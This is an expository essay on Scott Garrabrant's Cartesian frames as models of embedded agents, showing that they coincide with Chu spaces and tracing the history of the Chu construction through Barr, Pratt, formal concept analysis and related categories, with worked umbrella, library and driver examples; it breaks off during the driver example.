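# Cartesian frames and Chu spaces: one structure reached from two directions

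## What is a Cartesian frame, and what was it meant to do?

A Cartesian frame is a mathematical model of an agent and its surroundings. It has a set of options for the agent, a set of options for the environment, and a function that assigns a possible world to every pair of options, one from each set. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on the theory of AI alignment, introduced the idea on 22 October 2020 in *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, the first of twelve posts on the web forum LessWrong. He noted there that his frames are exactly Chu spaces, which category theorists had known since the 1970s. He gave them a new name because he was interpreting them as descriptions of agency.

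### An agent inside its own world

Most formal theories of rational action treat the agent and the environment as separate. At each step, the agent sends out an action and the environment returns an observation and a reward. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised learner, works this way. It considers every computable environment, gives more weight to those with shorter descriptions, and picks the action with the highest expected reward.

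*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) explains what is wrong with this picture through two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels, and he never has to think about himself. Emmy lives inside the world she wants to change. She is smaller than that world and made of the same material, and she has no fixed input and output channels. Her own decision is a fact about the world. Since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she does not take.

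Their five-and-ten problem is a simple example of the trouble this causes. An agent that cares only about money may take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. Suppose it knows itself well enough to be certain that it will take the ten. The probability that it takes the five is zero, so the expected value of taking the five, calculated as a conditional expectation, is zero divided by zero. Demski and Garrabrant also describe an agent that searches for proofs about the result of each choice. With enough time to search, one simple version proves that taking the ten would yield nothing, so it takes the five. The proof is valid because the agent does not take the ten, and a false premise implies anything.

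The problem is still open. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist and study the most direct repair, in which the agent uses a single universal distribution to model both its actions and its perceptions. They prove that its predictions can fail even in an environment that only repeats the agent's last action back to it, if an adversary selects the actions. After a standard normalisation, the same method learns to predict deterministic environments. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes another difficulty. AIXI is harder to compute than any environment among its hypotheses, so those hypotheses may not include a world that contains another AIXI.

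### What Garrabrant wanted to derive

Garrabrant objected that the usual models start with an agent and an environment joined by a stable input-output relation, and that they fix one division of the world into variables, with no way to switch to another division or level of detail.

Garrabrant kept the split between agent and environment but treated it as one of many ways to carve up the same set of possible worlds. Each way is a "frame". "Cartesian" alludes both to Descartes's soul, which stands apart from the physical world, and to the Cartesian product of two sets. *Cartesian Frames* (Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild, 2021), a later paper for philosophers, gives the example of a corporation. Depending on the level of description, the agent can be the whole corporation, its sales department, or a personal assistant who works in that department.

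Garrabrant planned to derive inputs, outputs and time from the theory instead of assuming them. He compared this plan with two older ones. Judea Pearl's work on causality starts from a joint probability distribution over many variables and derives a diagram of causes from its structure. Game theorists can write the same game as a table of complete strategies (the normal form) or as a tree of successive moves (the extensive form), and Garrabrant described much of his project as an attempt to recover the tree from the table. He hoped the resulting notions would tolerate approximation and depend less on exactly where one draws the line around the agent.

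### The definition

Let W be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over W is a triple C = (A, E, ·), where A is a set of agent options, E is a set of environment options, and · is a function from A × E to W. If the agent's option is a and the environment's is e, the resulting world is a · e. A finite frame can be drawn as a matrix with one row for each agent option, one column for each environment option, and a possible world in each cell.

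Garrabrant describes the elements of A as ways the agent can choose to be, so a row may stand for a single action, a whole policy such as "carry an umbrella if it rains", or everything the agent decides in a year. The worlds may be complete histories of the universe or coarse summaries that record only whether somebody got wet.

The matrix is a decision table with worlds in its cells instead of payoffs. Given two utility functions on W, one for the agent and one for the environment, replacing each world with its pair of utilities produces an ordinary game in normal form. The definition treats the two sides alike, since transposing the matrix gives another Cartesian frame in which agent and environment have swapped places.

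### Control and observation

A subset S of W represents a property of the world. The property "it is raining", for instance, is the set of all worlds in which it rains. Garrabrant's substitute for the agent's outputs is the collection of properties that the agent can force to hold or fail. A set S is ensurable if some agent option guarantees it whatever the environment does:

Ensure(C) = {S ⊆ W : ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a · e ∈ S}

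In the matrix, this means that at least one row lies wholly inside S. A set is preventable if at least one row lies wholly outside it:

Prevent(C) = {S ⊆ W : ∃a ∈ A, ∀e ∈ E, a · e ∉ S}

A set is controllable if the agent can do either:

Ctrl(C) = Ensure(C) ∩ Prevent(C)

An agent that can ensure S can also ensure every weaker property, because a row inside S is also inside any set that contains S. If we describe agents by what they can ensure instead of by their outputs, we don't have to decide whether a person's output is the mouse movement or the words on the screen, because both count if the person can ensure both.

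The substitute for inputs is the collection of properties on which the agent can condition its choice. Take two agent options, a₀ and a₁. The policy "if S, do a₀, and otherwise do a₁" corresponds to the following set of rows:

if(S, a₀, a₁) = {a ∈ A : ∀e ∈ E, (a · e ∈ S → a · e = a₀ · e) and (a · e ∉ S → a · e = a₁ · e)}

The set S is observable if the agent has such a row for every choice of a₀ and a₁:

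Obs(C) = {S ⊆ W : ∀a₀, a₁ ∈ A, if(S, a₀, a₁) is not empty}

Observable sets are closed under "not", "and" and "or", so an agent that can condition on rain and on wind can also condition on rain without wind. Unlike standard models, this definition does not separate raw sensory data from what the agent could infer from them.

### The umbrella frames

Garrabrant illustrates the definitions with an agent that may carry an umbrella (u) or not (n), in weather that may be rainy (r) or sunny (s). The four worlds are ur, us, nr and ns. Without a forecast, the frame has two rows.

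| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |

The controllable sets are {ur, us}, "the agent has an umbrella", and {nr, ns}, "the agent has no umbrella". The top row lies inside {ur, us} and the bottom row lies outside it, and for {nr, ns} the rows swap roles. A set of three worlds, such as {ur, us, nr}, is ensurable because it contains a whole row, but not preventable because both rows have an entry in it. The set {ur, nr}, "it is raining", is neither, because each row has one entry inside it and one outside.

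Only the empty set and W are observable, and any agent observes those trivially. "The agent has an umbrella", the set {ur, us}, is not observable. Let a₀ be n and a₁ be u, and consider the required row's entry in the rain column. If that entry is in the set, it must match n's entry, nr, which is not in the set. If it is outside the set, it must match u's entry, ur, which is in the set. The same contradiction arises for any set that contains one entry of a column and omits another, which leaves only "rain" and "sun", since they consist of whole columns. Conditioning on rain would require a row with the entries ur and ns, and the matrix has no such row.

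If the agent sees the weather before it decides, it also has two conditional policies: carry the umbrella exactly when it rains (u↔r), or exactly when the sun shines (u↔s).

| | r | s |
|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us |
| n | nr | ns |
| u↔r | ur | ns |
| u↔s | nr | us |

The controllable sets are now {ur, us}, {nr, ns}, {ur, ns} and {nr, us}. Each is one of the four rows, and each has another row that shares no element with it. The agent can therefore control whether its umbrella matches the weather, but not the weather itself. The observable sets are the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns} and W. Rain is observable because every combination of a rain entry with a sun entry occurs as a row. The matrix does not determine which rows are basic actions and which are policies built from them. One could start from u and n, or equally from "match the rain" and "match the sun", and build the other two rows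 from those.

In the last version, a meteor may strike before the agent is born. This adds a column m and a fifth world, also called m.

| | r | s | m |
|---|---|---|---|
| u | ur | us | m |
| n | nr | ns | m |
| u↔r | ur | ns | m |
| u↔s | nr | us | m |

Nothing is controllable here. Every row contains the world m, so any ensurable set, which must contain a complete row, also contains m. No row avoids such a set, so the agent cannot prevent it. The agent can still ensure {ur, us, m}, meaning "if there is no meteor, the agent has an umbrella", and deleting the meteor column gives it controllable sets again.

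There are now eight observable sets: the empty set, {ur, nr}, {us, ns}, {m}, {ur, nr, us, ns}, {ur, nr, m}, {us, ns, m} and W. These are all the unions of whole columns. Each is observable because the rows still combine freely under rain and sun and all agree under the meteor. So the agent "observes" a meteor that strikes before the agent exists, which is not what the word normally means.

Two extreme cases clarify the technical sense of "observe". A bystander with one row, facing an environment with four columns ur, nr, us and ns, controls nothing and observes all sixteen subsets of W, because an agent with a single option automatically satisfies every conditional policy. An agent with four rows and a single column controls every set except the empty set and W, and observes only those two. In ordinary speech, we would call the bystander blind and the other agent all-seeing. Garrabrant replies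 that the theory describes only which choices an agent has, and that the nearest thing it has to an input is whatever those choices can depend on. He also proved that no set is both controllable and observable if the environment has at least one option.

### What the formalism leaves out

A frame has no utilities or probabilities, and it does not predict what the agent will do. Garrabrant said explicitly that he was building a calculus of what an agent could do, to which others might later add preferences and behaviour. Garrabrant and colleagues present this restriction as a division of labour, in which decision theorists have mostly studied how to evaluate acts and the frames describe the acts themselves.

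One of their examples shows that a frame alone does not determine what an agent should choose. A driver may take the seaside road or the highway, in rain, cloud or sun. Each cell contains a number for how much she likes that outcome. The seaside road scores 1 in rain, 5 in cloud and 7 in sun, while the highway scores 5 in all weathers. This is a legitimate frame because W may be any set, including a set of numbers. A driver who maximises expected utility should prefer the seaside road only if sun is more than twice as likely as rain, but the frame does not include those probabilities. In their conclusion, they list a probability measure over environments as work still to do, and they expect utility to be easier to add.

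The formalism also assumes free choice, which limits what it can do for Emmy. A frame for the five-and-ten problem would have one row for each bill, with the resulting sum of money as the entry. The difficulty was how an agent that can predict itself should fill in the row it will not choose. A Cartesian frame starts with both rows filled in, so it does not resolve this puzzle about counterfactual choice. It does offer a precise language for comparing different boundaries around an agent.

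### A little category theory

Comparing frames requires some vocabulary from category theory, which studies mathematical objects through their relations to one another. The definitions below follow Abramsky and Tzevelekos's *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic* (2011).

A **category** consists of objects and of arrows, also called morphisms, that run from one object to another. When one arrow ends where another begins, the two compose into a single arrow. Composition is associative, so h ∘ (g ∘ f) = (h ∘ g) ∘ f, and every object has an identity arrow, which leaves unchanged any arrow it is composed with. For example, the addresses in a town form a category with routes as arrows. Routes compose by joining end to end, and staying put is the identity. The standard mathematical example has sets as objects and functions as arrows. The same objects can belong to different categories.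 Eugenia Cheng points out in *Categories*, the opening chapter of *The Joy of Abstraction*, that whole numbers can be related by size or by divisibility, and that each relation gives a different category.

An **isomorphism** is an arrow i from A to B that has an inverse, an arrow j from B to A such that j ∘ i and i ∘ j are both identities. Quanta Magazine's *Is There Math Beyond the Equal Sign?* opens with the example of a pair of shoes and a pair of gloves. They are different things, but they are isomorphic as sets because matching left with left and right with right works in both directions.

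A **functor** is a map from one category to another that sends objects to objects and arrows to arrows, and preserves identities and composition. For example, we can replace every address in the town with its district, and every route with the list of districts it passes through. This is a functor because two routes joined end to end become two district routes joined end to end. Garrabrant uses functors in much the same way, to pass from a detailed set of worlds to a coarser one.

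The **product** of A and B is an object A × B with an arrow to A and an arrow to B, such that any object C with its own arrows to A and B has exactly one arrow to A × B that agrees with them. For sets, the product is the set of ordered pairs. For example, if a restaurant meal is any starter with any main course, the set of meals is the product of the set of starters and the set of mains. A rule for choosing a starter and a rule for choosing a main together determine exactly one rule for choosing a meal.

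Reversing all the arrows in this definition gives the **coproduct**, A + B. For sets, it is the disjoint union, which keeps a separate copy of each element the two sets share. Suppose the restaurant merges its lunch and dinner menus into one list, and soup, which is on both, appears twice, labeled by menu. A price list for lunch and a price list for dinner together determine exactly one price list for the merged menu. Mathematicians call this "definition by cases".

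The forecast frame uses both constructions. In *Cartesian Frames* (2020), the slides for a talk on 25 October 2020, Garrabrant builds it from two smaller frames. One has only a rain column and the other only a sun column, and both have the rows u and n. Their product in the category of frames has pairs of rows as its agent options and the disjoint union of the columns as its environment options. The pair (u, n), an umbrella in rain and none in sun, is the policy u↔r, and the four pairs are the four rows of the forecast frame.

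## What is a Chu space, and how often has the idea been found?

Vaughan Pratt, a computer scientist at Stanford University, defines a Chu space in his lecture notes *Chu Spaces* (1999) as "simply a matrix over a set". A Cartesian frame is such a matrix whose entries are possible worlds. The general notion appeared in functional analysis in the 1940s, then in category theory, logic and computer science, and several people reached it independently.

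### A matrix and a pair of maps

A Chu space over a set K is a triple (A, r, X), where A and X are sets and r is a function from A × X to K. Pratt calls K the alphabet, the elements of A points, and the elements of X states. A Chu space can be written as a matrix with a row for each point and a column for each state, where the entry in row a and column x is r(a, x). There are no further conditions, so the matrix may have identical rows or identical columns.

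The notion of a morphism, or Chu transform, has more content. A morphism from (A, r, X) to (B, s, Y) consists of two functions, f : A → B and g : Y → X, such that

s(f(a), y) = r(a, g(y)) for every a in A and every y in Y.

The function f maps points of the source to points of the target, and g maps states of the target back to states of the source. For every point a of the source and state y of the target, the equation requires the entry for f(a) and y in the target's matrix to be the same letter as the entry for a and g(y) in the source's matrix.

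In one example, a small library is a Chu space whose points are three novels and whose states are two questions, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no".

| | In French? | Over 300 pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Candide | 1 | 0 |
| Germinal | 1 | 1 |
| Middlemarch | 0 | 1 |

The target has two shelves and one question.

| | For French books? |
|---|---|
| Left shelf | 1 |
| Right shelf | 0 |

Let f put *Candide* and *Germinal* on the left shelf and *Middlemarch* on the right, and let g send the question about shelves to "In French?". The equation holds because each book's entry under "In French?" matches its shelf's entry under the shelf question. If f instead puts all three novels on the left shelf, no choice of g works, because every book's shelf then has a 1 and the book matrix has no column of three 1s.

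The example also shows why g runs backward. A question about a book's shelf is indirectly a question about the book. But "Over 300 pages?" can't be turned into a question about shelves, because *Candide* and *Germinal* share a shelf and differ in length.

To compose two morphisms, we compose the forward maps in order and the backward maps in the opposite order. Transposing the matrix gives the dual space, in which points and states are swapped. Swapping the two sides of the equation gives the condition for (g, f) to be a morphism from the dual of the target to the dual of the source. The category of Chu spaces over K is therefore self-dual, meaning that reversing all its arrows gives the same category.

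Pratt's mailing-list post *The notion of Chu space* (1997) gives another way to picture Chu spaces, as generalized topological spaces. A topological space is a set of points with a chosen family of subsets, called open sets, that is closed under unions and finite intersections. It can be written as a matrix with a row for each point, a column for each open set, a 1 wherever the point belongs to the set, and a 0 elsewhere. Pratt gets Chu spaces by dropping the closure conditions and allowing more than two degrees of membership.

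The usual definition of continuity already gives a Chu transform. A function f is continuous if, for every open set U of the target, the points that f sends into U form an open set of the source. Let g(U) be that set. Then f(a) lies in U exactly when a lies in g(U), which is the equation for a Chu transform.

### The general construction

The nLab article *Chu construction* generalizes the idea from sets and functions to any closed symmetric monoidal category V with pullbacks. "Monoidal" means that any two objects E and F have a tensor product E ⊗ F, and "symmetric" that their order does not matter. "Closed" means that the arrows from E to F form an object of V, the internal hom E ⊸ F. Pullbacks let us select the pairs that satisfy an equation. For a chosen object ⊥ of V, an object of Chu(V, ⊥) is a pair (E, E′) of objects of V together with an arrow from E ⊗ E′ to ⊥. A morphism from (E,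 E′) to (F, F′) is a pair of arrows, E → F and F′ → E′, for which the two resulting arrows from E ⊗ F′ to ⊥ are equal. If V is the category of sets, with the ordinary product as the tensor product, the set of functions as the internal hom, and the alphabet K as ⊥, the result is Chu(Set, K), the category of the previous paragraphs.

### Barr's search for self-dual categories

Michael Barr, a category theorist at McGill University, recounted the history of the construction in *The Chu Construction* (1996) and *The Chu Construction: History of an Idea* (2006). It began during his sabbatical in Zürich in 1975, when he was looking for categories that are dual to themselves. Many famous dualities instead connect two different categories, such as Boolean algebras and a certain kind of topological space. Barr also wanted the dual of an object to consist of the maps from it into one fixed "dualising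 object", much as the dual of a vector space consists of the linear maps from it into the numbers. He later called categories with these properties star-autonomous.

Most of the known candidates lacked part of the required structure. Finite abelian groups have an internal hom but no dualising object. Locally compact abelian groups have a dualising object, the circle, but their internal hom is not always defined. Complete semi-lattices have both. Barr built more examples by hand, with difficulty. While drafting a monograph on the subject, he began to worry that such an elaborate theory had so few examples.

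Barr found a solution in textbooks on topological vector spaces, which he had read for one of those examples. Each textbook described pairs. A pair consists of two vector spaces E and E′ and a pairing, which is a function that takes a vector from each space, returns a complex number, and is linear in both arguments. The textbooks used pairs to keep track of the many topologies a dual space can carry. Barr wondered whether the pairs had an internal hom of their own.

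He found one by solving for unknowns. Write P for the pair (E, E′), Q for (F, F′), and Q* for the dual (F′, F). The first component of P ⊸ Q should be the collection of morphisms from P to Q, and the first component of P ⊗ Q should be E ⊗ F. The second components were unknown. But in every star-autonomous category P ⊗ Q is the dual of P ⊸ Q*, and here taking the dual only swaps the components. So the known half of each formula supplies the missing half of the other:

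P ⊸ Q = (morphisms from P to Q, E ⊗ F′)

P ⊗ Q = (E ⊗ F, morphisms from P to Q*)

For sets, the internal hom from (A, r, X) to (B, s, Y) is a matrix with a row for each morphism (f, g) and a column for each pair of a point a in A and a state y in Y. The entry is s(f(a), y), which equals r(a, g(y)) by the definition of a morphism.

Barr wrote that such formulas suggest a result without proving it, and that "amazingly" everything worked. The argument did not depend on vector spaces. Barr gave the remaining "morass of details" to his student Po-Hsiang Chu, who needed a topic for a master's degree. Chu finished his thesis in 1978, and his work appeared as an appendix to Barr's monograph in 1979. The construction, which is named after Chu because he verified it, increased Barr's examples of star-autonomous categories from six to infinitely many.

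Barr had assumed that the pairs came from Alexander Grothendieck, but later traced them to George Mackey's 1942 doctoral thesis, which Mackey published in 1945. Mackey suggested that for certain spaces one could replace the topology with a "distinguished family of linear functionals" (linear maps into the numbers). Different vectors could have the same value under every functional, so Mackey merged such vectors before forming a dual. Chu's version keeps these duplicates and forms the dual by swapping the two sides.

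Neither Mackey nor Grothendieck made the pairs into a category. Barr found no one who had defined morphisms between pairs in general, though he described his search as not very extensive, and some authors had defined them for pairs without duplicates. This evidence suggests that Mackey introduced the objects and Barr introduced the general morphism and the internal hom. Barr also thought that Mackey might have meant the pairs to be studied in their own right, a proposal that nobody took up at the time.

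### How it should have been found

Both of Barr's accounts include a "rational reconstruction", a tidy route to the same construction, which he says nobody took. It starts with any category C and forms pairs (U, U′) of its objects. An arrow from (U, U′) to (V, V′) consists of an arrow from U to V and an arrow from V′ to U′, with no equation required. Swapping the members of each pair makes this category its own dual. If C has products, a tensor product and an internal hom, the method of solving for unknowns again yields a star-autonomous category. When C is the category of sets, these pairs are the Chu spaces over a one-letter alphabet, where every entry is the same and so the equation for morphisms always holds.

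Chu spaces over larger alphabets arise from monoid actions. In algebra, a monoid is a set with an associative multiplication and a unit, and it can act on other objects, as numbers act on vectors by scaling them. Let I be the unit for the tensor product of C, and ⊥ any object of C. The pair (I, ⊥) is a monoid in the category of pairs, and Barr found that the objects on which it acts are exactly those of Chu(C, ⊥). For sets, an action of (I, K) on (A, X) amounts to assigning each state in X a function from A to K, which is the state's column in the matrix.

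This route does not require vector spaces or Mackey's work. Barr described the discovery it might have led to as one that "could have been but wasn't". He saw the route himself only in the 1990s, while working on a version of the construction in which the order of a tensor product matters.

One of the categories Barr had built by hand consisted of topological abelian groups, but he never compared it with the Chu construction on abelian groups with the circle as ⊥. He later called this a mistake. If one keeps only the pairs without duplicates, that construction gives a category equivalent to a category of topological abelian groups that includes all the locally compact ones. Barr did not know whether this was the category he had built.

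### Eight quiet years and a revival

After 1979, the construction was more or less forgotten, "not least by me", as Barr put it. Interest returned in 1987 with linear logic, Jean-Yves Girard's system in which a proof uses up its premises. Star-autonomous categories provide models of linear logic, and the Chu construction produces many of them. That summer, Barr gave Girard a copy of his monograph at a conference in Boulder, Colorado. De Paiva and Pratt (2006), in their *Preface* to a journal volume on Chu spaces, recall that Barr, Robert Seely, Martin Hyland and Valeria de Paiva all spoke at Boulder about modelling linear logic with star-autonomous categories.

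In *Reply to Simpson* (1997), Pratt wrote that he first heard of Chu spaces in 1989 but did not grasp their significance until 1992. By then he and his student Vineet Gupta were looking for a model of concurrent processes, computations in which several events can happen independently. They had developed structures called partial distributive lattices for this purpose, and found that these were equivalent to Chu spaces over {0, 1}. The points are events, and the states are the configurations of events that can have occurred. Barr says that Pratt and Gupta "rediscovered" the construction, but since Pratt had known of Chu spaces for about three years, it may be more accurate to say that he recognised them in his own work.

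In 1993 Pratt showed that a Chu space over an alphabet of 2ⁿ letters can represent any structure given by a relation among n elements. A group, for example, is determined by the triples (a, b, c) for which a times b equals c, so Chu spaces over eight letters can represent groups and the usual maps between them. In 1996 he showed that every small category embeds in the Chu spaces over a suitable alphabet. From these results, he argued that Chu spaces are universal for concrete mathematics, and that linear logic is best understood as the logic of concrete mathematics and not just as a logic of resources.

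Some logicians doubted that the subject would last. Asked whether there was any reason to expect the half-life of Chu spaces to exceed five years, Pratt replied in his 1997 message that the concept was already about twenty years old and that four people had presented papers on it at a conference that summer. His enthusiasm also brought Barr back to the construction, as a setting for expressing almost all theories of duality.

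### The same matrix under other names

The two-valued matrix has many names, and Jon Barwise and Jerry Seligman list several of them in a note in *Information Flow* (1997). Garrett Birkhoff wrote about "polarities" in 1940, two years before Mackey's thesis, and researchers in formal concept analysis call the same objects "contexts".

Rudolf Wille and others developed formal concept analysis in Germany in the 1980s as a method for finding structure in data. A formal context consists of a set of objects, a set of attributes, and a relation that records which objects have which attributes. The library matrix above is a formal context. Zhang and Shen (2006) point out in *Approximable Concepts, Chu Spaces, and Information Systems* that formal contexts and Chu spaces over {0, 1} are the same objects.

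Formal concept analysts have paid little attention to morphisms, because they have studied contexts almost exclusively one at a time, looking for the "concepts" in each. A set of attributes is a concept if it contains every attribute common to all the objects that have the whole set. Suppose object 1 has attributes a and b, and object 2 has only a. Then {a} is a concept, because both objects have a and they share no other attribute. But {b} is not a concept, because the only object with b also has a.

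Zhang and Shen use this context to show that Chu transforms can fail to preserve concepts. In a second context, both objects have both attributes. One Chu transform between the two contexts leaves the attributes unchanged and sends both objects of the second context back to object 1 of the original. But {a} is no longer a concept in the second context, because every object with a also has b. Chu transforms are therefore not the natural maps for studying concepts, and Pascal Hitzler and Zhang have since proposed a different kind of morphism between contexts.

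Steven Vickers's topological systems, from his textbook *Topology via Logic* (1989), put extra structure on the columns. A topological system has a set of points, a collection of "opens", and a relation that records which points lie in which opens. The opens form a frame, which means that one can combine any number of them with "or" and finitely many with "and". The relation must respect these operations, so a point lies in "U and V" exactly when it lies in both. Every topological system is therefore a Chu space over {0, 1}, but most Chu spaces are not topological systems. A morphism of topological systems is a Chu transform whose backward map also preserves the frame operations. The equation that defines a Chu transform already guarantees this unless different opens contain exactly the same points, which can happen in Vickers's systems but not in an ordinary topological space.

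Barwise and Seligman's objects and morphisms both match those of Chu spaces. They wanted a theory of how one thing can carry information about another, and began with "classifications", which relate particular things, called tokens, to types. In one of their running examples, a classification of bulbs might have the types "lit", "unlit" and "live", while a classification of whole flashlights might use the vocabulary of electrical engineering. An "infomorphism" from bulbs to flashlights translates each type of bulb into a type of flashlight, and sends each flashlight back to its own bulb. It must satisfy the Chu equation for the alphabet {0, 1}, so, for example, a flashlight's bulb must be lit exactly when the flashlight has the type that translates "lit".

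Infomorphisms differ from Chu transforms only in direction. If we treat tokens as points, an infomorphism from bulbs to flashlights is a Chu transform from flashlights to bulbs. Barwise and Seligman say they could have chosen either direction. They took theirs from logic, where an interpretation of arithmetic in set theory maps sentences of arithmetic to sentences of set theory, but models of set theory to models of arithmetic.

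They acknowledged that they had "rediscovered [Chu spaces] in a roundabout way", and that specialists already knew much of the mathematics in three of their chapters. For example, Chu had proved the existence of colimits, which they use to assemble a system from its parts, in his appendix eighteen years earlier. De Paiva and Pratt accept this account and call the book "yet another independent rediscovery of Chu spaces".

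### Relatives that use an implication

De Paiva came to a very similar category from Kurt Gödel's 1958 Dialectica interpretation, which translates arithmetic into statements about computable functions. While writing her thesis at Cambridge under Hyland, she found that her category had a tensor product and an internal hom that worked together, but that the tensor product was not a categorical product. De Paiva (2020) recalled in an online discussion that Hyland remarked that Girard had been saying interesting things about such situations. Seely then gave her his slot at Boulder to present the result as a model of linear logic. At Girard's suggestion, she later worked out a variant closer to the Chu construction.

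Peter Vojtáš arrived at the same kind of category in set theory. Andreas Blass noticed the match and compared the two in *Questions and Answers* (1995). There he also found the same morphisms in complexity theory, where they describe ways to reduce one search problem to another. He called the category PV, after de Paiva and Vojtáš. De Paiva later called the connection "Blass' Insight" in slides for a talk to philosophers of mathematics.

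The title of Blass's paper suggests a way to read the matrix. Let the states be questions and the points be possible answers, with a 1 where the answer is correct. A morphism sends each question y of the target back to a question g(y) of the source, and each answer a of the source forward to an answer f(a) of the target. The condition is

if r(a, g(y)) = 1, then s(f(a), y) = 1.

In words, a correct answer to the translated question must become a correct answer to the original one. It does not matter what happens to wrong answers. Someone who can solve the source problem can then solve the target problem.

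Vojtáš studied the cardinal characteristics of the continuum. These are infinite numbers, and one of them is the smallest number of sequences of natural numbers needed so that every sequence is eventually outgrown by one of them. In this example, a question is a sequence, and a correct answer is a sequence that eventually outgrows it. Given a morphism from one such problem to another, f turns any set that contains a correct answer to every question of the source into a set, no larger, that contains a correct answer to every question of the target. The target therefore needs at most as many answers as the source, so set theorists can prove an inequality between two of these infinite numbers by finding a morphism.

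PV has the same objects as Chu(Set, {0, 1}), but more morphisms. Every Chu transform satisfies the implication, but the converse fails for the misfiled library. With all three novels on the left shelf, s(f(a), y) is always 1, so the implication holds whichever question g selects, although no Chu transform exists. The duality also differs, because transposing the matrix reverses the implication, and one must also exchange 0 and 1 to obtain a morphism in the other direction. The tensor product and internal hom are different too. De Paiva (2007), in *Dialectica and Chu Constructions*, says that the two constructions have the same objects but are "rather different in other ways". A theorem about Chu spaces that uses the equation therefore needs a new proof for her categories.

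### Why the structure keeps turning up

Chu spaces are easy to find because they have so little structure. A Chu space over a two-letter alphabet is just another way to write down a relation between two sets, as nLab notes in *Chu spaces, simple examples*. Johan van Benthem gives everyday instances in *Information Transfer across Chu Spaces* (2000): objects and the sets they belong to, models and the formulas true in them, tokens and their types. If two theories share only these objects, that is weak evidence that they share an idea.

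A shared definition of morphism is much better evidence, and it too has a simple source. A function turns any description of its outputs into a description of its inputs. Barwise and Seligman work out the simplest case, in which the tokens are the elements of a set and the types are all its subsets. An infomorphism is then just a function together with its inverse image, which sends each subset of the target to the set of elements that the function maps into it.

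Many familiar mathematical maps follow this pattern. A function between partial orders preserves the order exactly when the inverse image of every upward-closed set is upward-closed, and a function between topological spaces is continuous exactly when the inverse image of every open set is open. According to nLab, this is why topological spaces, partial orders and vector spaces over the two-element field all fit inside Chu spaces over {0, 1}, with their usual maps as the Chu transforms. Anyone who starts from one of these examples and discards the conditions peculiar to it will end up with the same definition. The announcement of an early Stanford seminar on joint work by Barr, Gupta and Pratt similarly lists linear transformations, continuous functions and maps between Boolean theories as ways to read the morphisms.

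The choice between the equation and the implication seems to depend on the purpose. Reducing one problem to another only requires that correct answers stay correct. A translation between languages must also keep false sentences false, so Barwise and Seligman needed "exactly when".

The number of discoveries depends on what counts as one. If a discovery must include both the general matrix and the equation, two cases clearly qualify before Garrabrant's: Barr with Chu in the 1970s and Barwise with Seligman in the 1990s. Pratt and Gupta are a doubtful third. Even Barr's case is open to question, since he took the pairs from textbooks and wrote that the construction was "born out of need, with a number of midwives, but no real discoverer".

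Most of this work uses an alphabet of only two letters, and van Benthem observes that most examples in practice are of this kind. But Barr's pairings take values in the complex numbers, and Pratt let the alphabet grow with the structure he wanted to represent. Garrabrant's frames usually need a larger alphabet too, with one letter for each possible world.

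## In what sense are the two the same?

A Cartesian frame over W is a Chu space whose alphabet is W. The definitions are short enough to check this with a small table of corresponding terms.

| Cartesian frames | Chu spaces | In the matrix |
|---|---|---|
| agent option | point | row |
| environment option | state | column |
| possible world | letter | entry |
| set W of possible worlds | alphabet K | the permitted entries |
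| morphism | Chu transform | rows forward, columns backward |
| dual | dual | transpose |

### Checking the identity

The objects are the same, since a Cartesian frame and a Chu space are each defined as two sets and a function from their product to a third set, with no further conditions.

For the morphisms, take two frames C = (A, E, ·) and D = (B, F, ⋆) over the same W. A morphism from C to D consists of functions g : A → B and h : F → E such that

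a · h(f) = g(a) ⋆ f for every a in A and every f in F.

This is the equation for a Chu transform with its sides swapped. Readers who move between the two literatures can confuse the two maps, because g is the forward map in Garrabrant and colleagues' notation but the backward map in nLab's.

Composition follows the same rule on both sides. The morphism (g₀, h₀) followed by (g₁, h₁) is (g₁ ∘ g₀, h₀ ∘ h₁). To confirm that this pair satisfies the equation, apply the equation for each morphism in turn:

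a · h₀(h₁(e)) = g₀(a) · h₁(e) = g₁(g₀(a)) · e

Here a is an agent option of the first frame, e is an environment option of the last, and each dot is the evaluation function of the frame whose options it combines. The identity morphism is a pair of identity functions. The dual transposes the matrix and turns (g, h) into (h, g), as it does for Chu spaces.

Cartesian frames and Chu spaces also have the same unit for the tensor product and the same dualising object. For sets, the general construction on nLab gives a unit that is a matrix with one row and a column for every letter, and a dualising object that is its transpose. The unit is the bystander's frame from the umbrella examples, which Garrabrant and colleagues write as 1. The dualising object is the frame from those examples in which the agent has a single column, which they write as ⊥.

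The main difference in convention is the alphabet, which for Chu spaces is usually {0, 1}. According to nLab, one can replace it with any set if one modifies the theory suitably. The definitions above need no modification, but we have to think of columns differently. A column of a two-letter Chu space amounts to the set of points where it has a 1, whereas a column of a frame is a function from agent options to worlds and has no natural complement. Each W also has its own category, with no morphisms between frames over different sets of worlds.

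One can still turn a frame into a two-letter Chu space by choosing a property S and replacing each world with 1 if it has the property and 0 if it lacks it. Garrabrant and colleagues define such a translation for any function from one set of worlds to another, and it leaves morphisms unchanged. In the umbrella frame without a forecast, "the agent has an umbrella" gives the rows 1 1 and 0 0. A row of 1s means the agent can ensure the property, and a row of 0s means the agent can prevent it. "It is raining" gives the row 1 0 twice, so the agent can neither ensure nor prevent it.

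This translation loses information about what the agent can observe. Rain is observable in the frame with a forecast but not in the frame without one, yet "it is raining" gives 1 0 in every row of both. Observability depends on which worlds appear in the cells, so the larger alphabet matters.

### One morphism, cell by cell

The driver in the earlier example could take the seaside road or the highway. Garrabrant and colleagues extend the example by letting her discover a country road, which is as fast as the highway, has a nice view and does not depend on the weather. The original frame C, with her score for each outcome, has two rows.

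| C | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The new frame D has three.

| D | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| country | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Both frames have the same alphabet, a set of numbers that includes 6, even though 6 does not occur in C.

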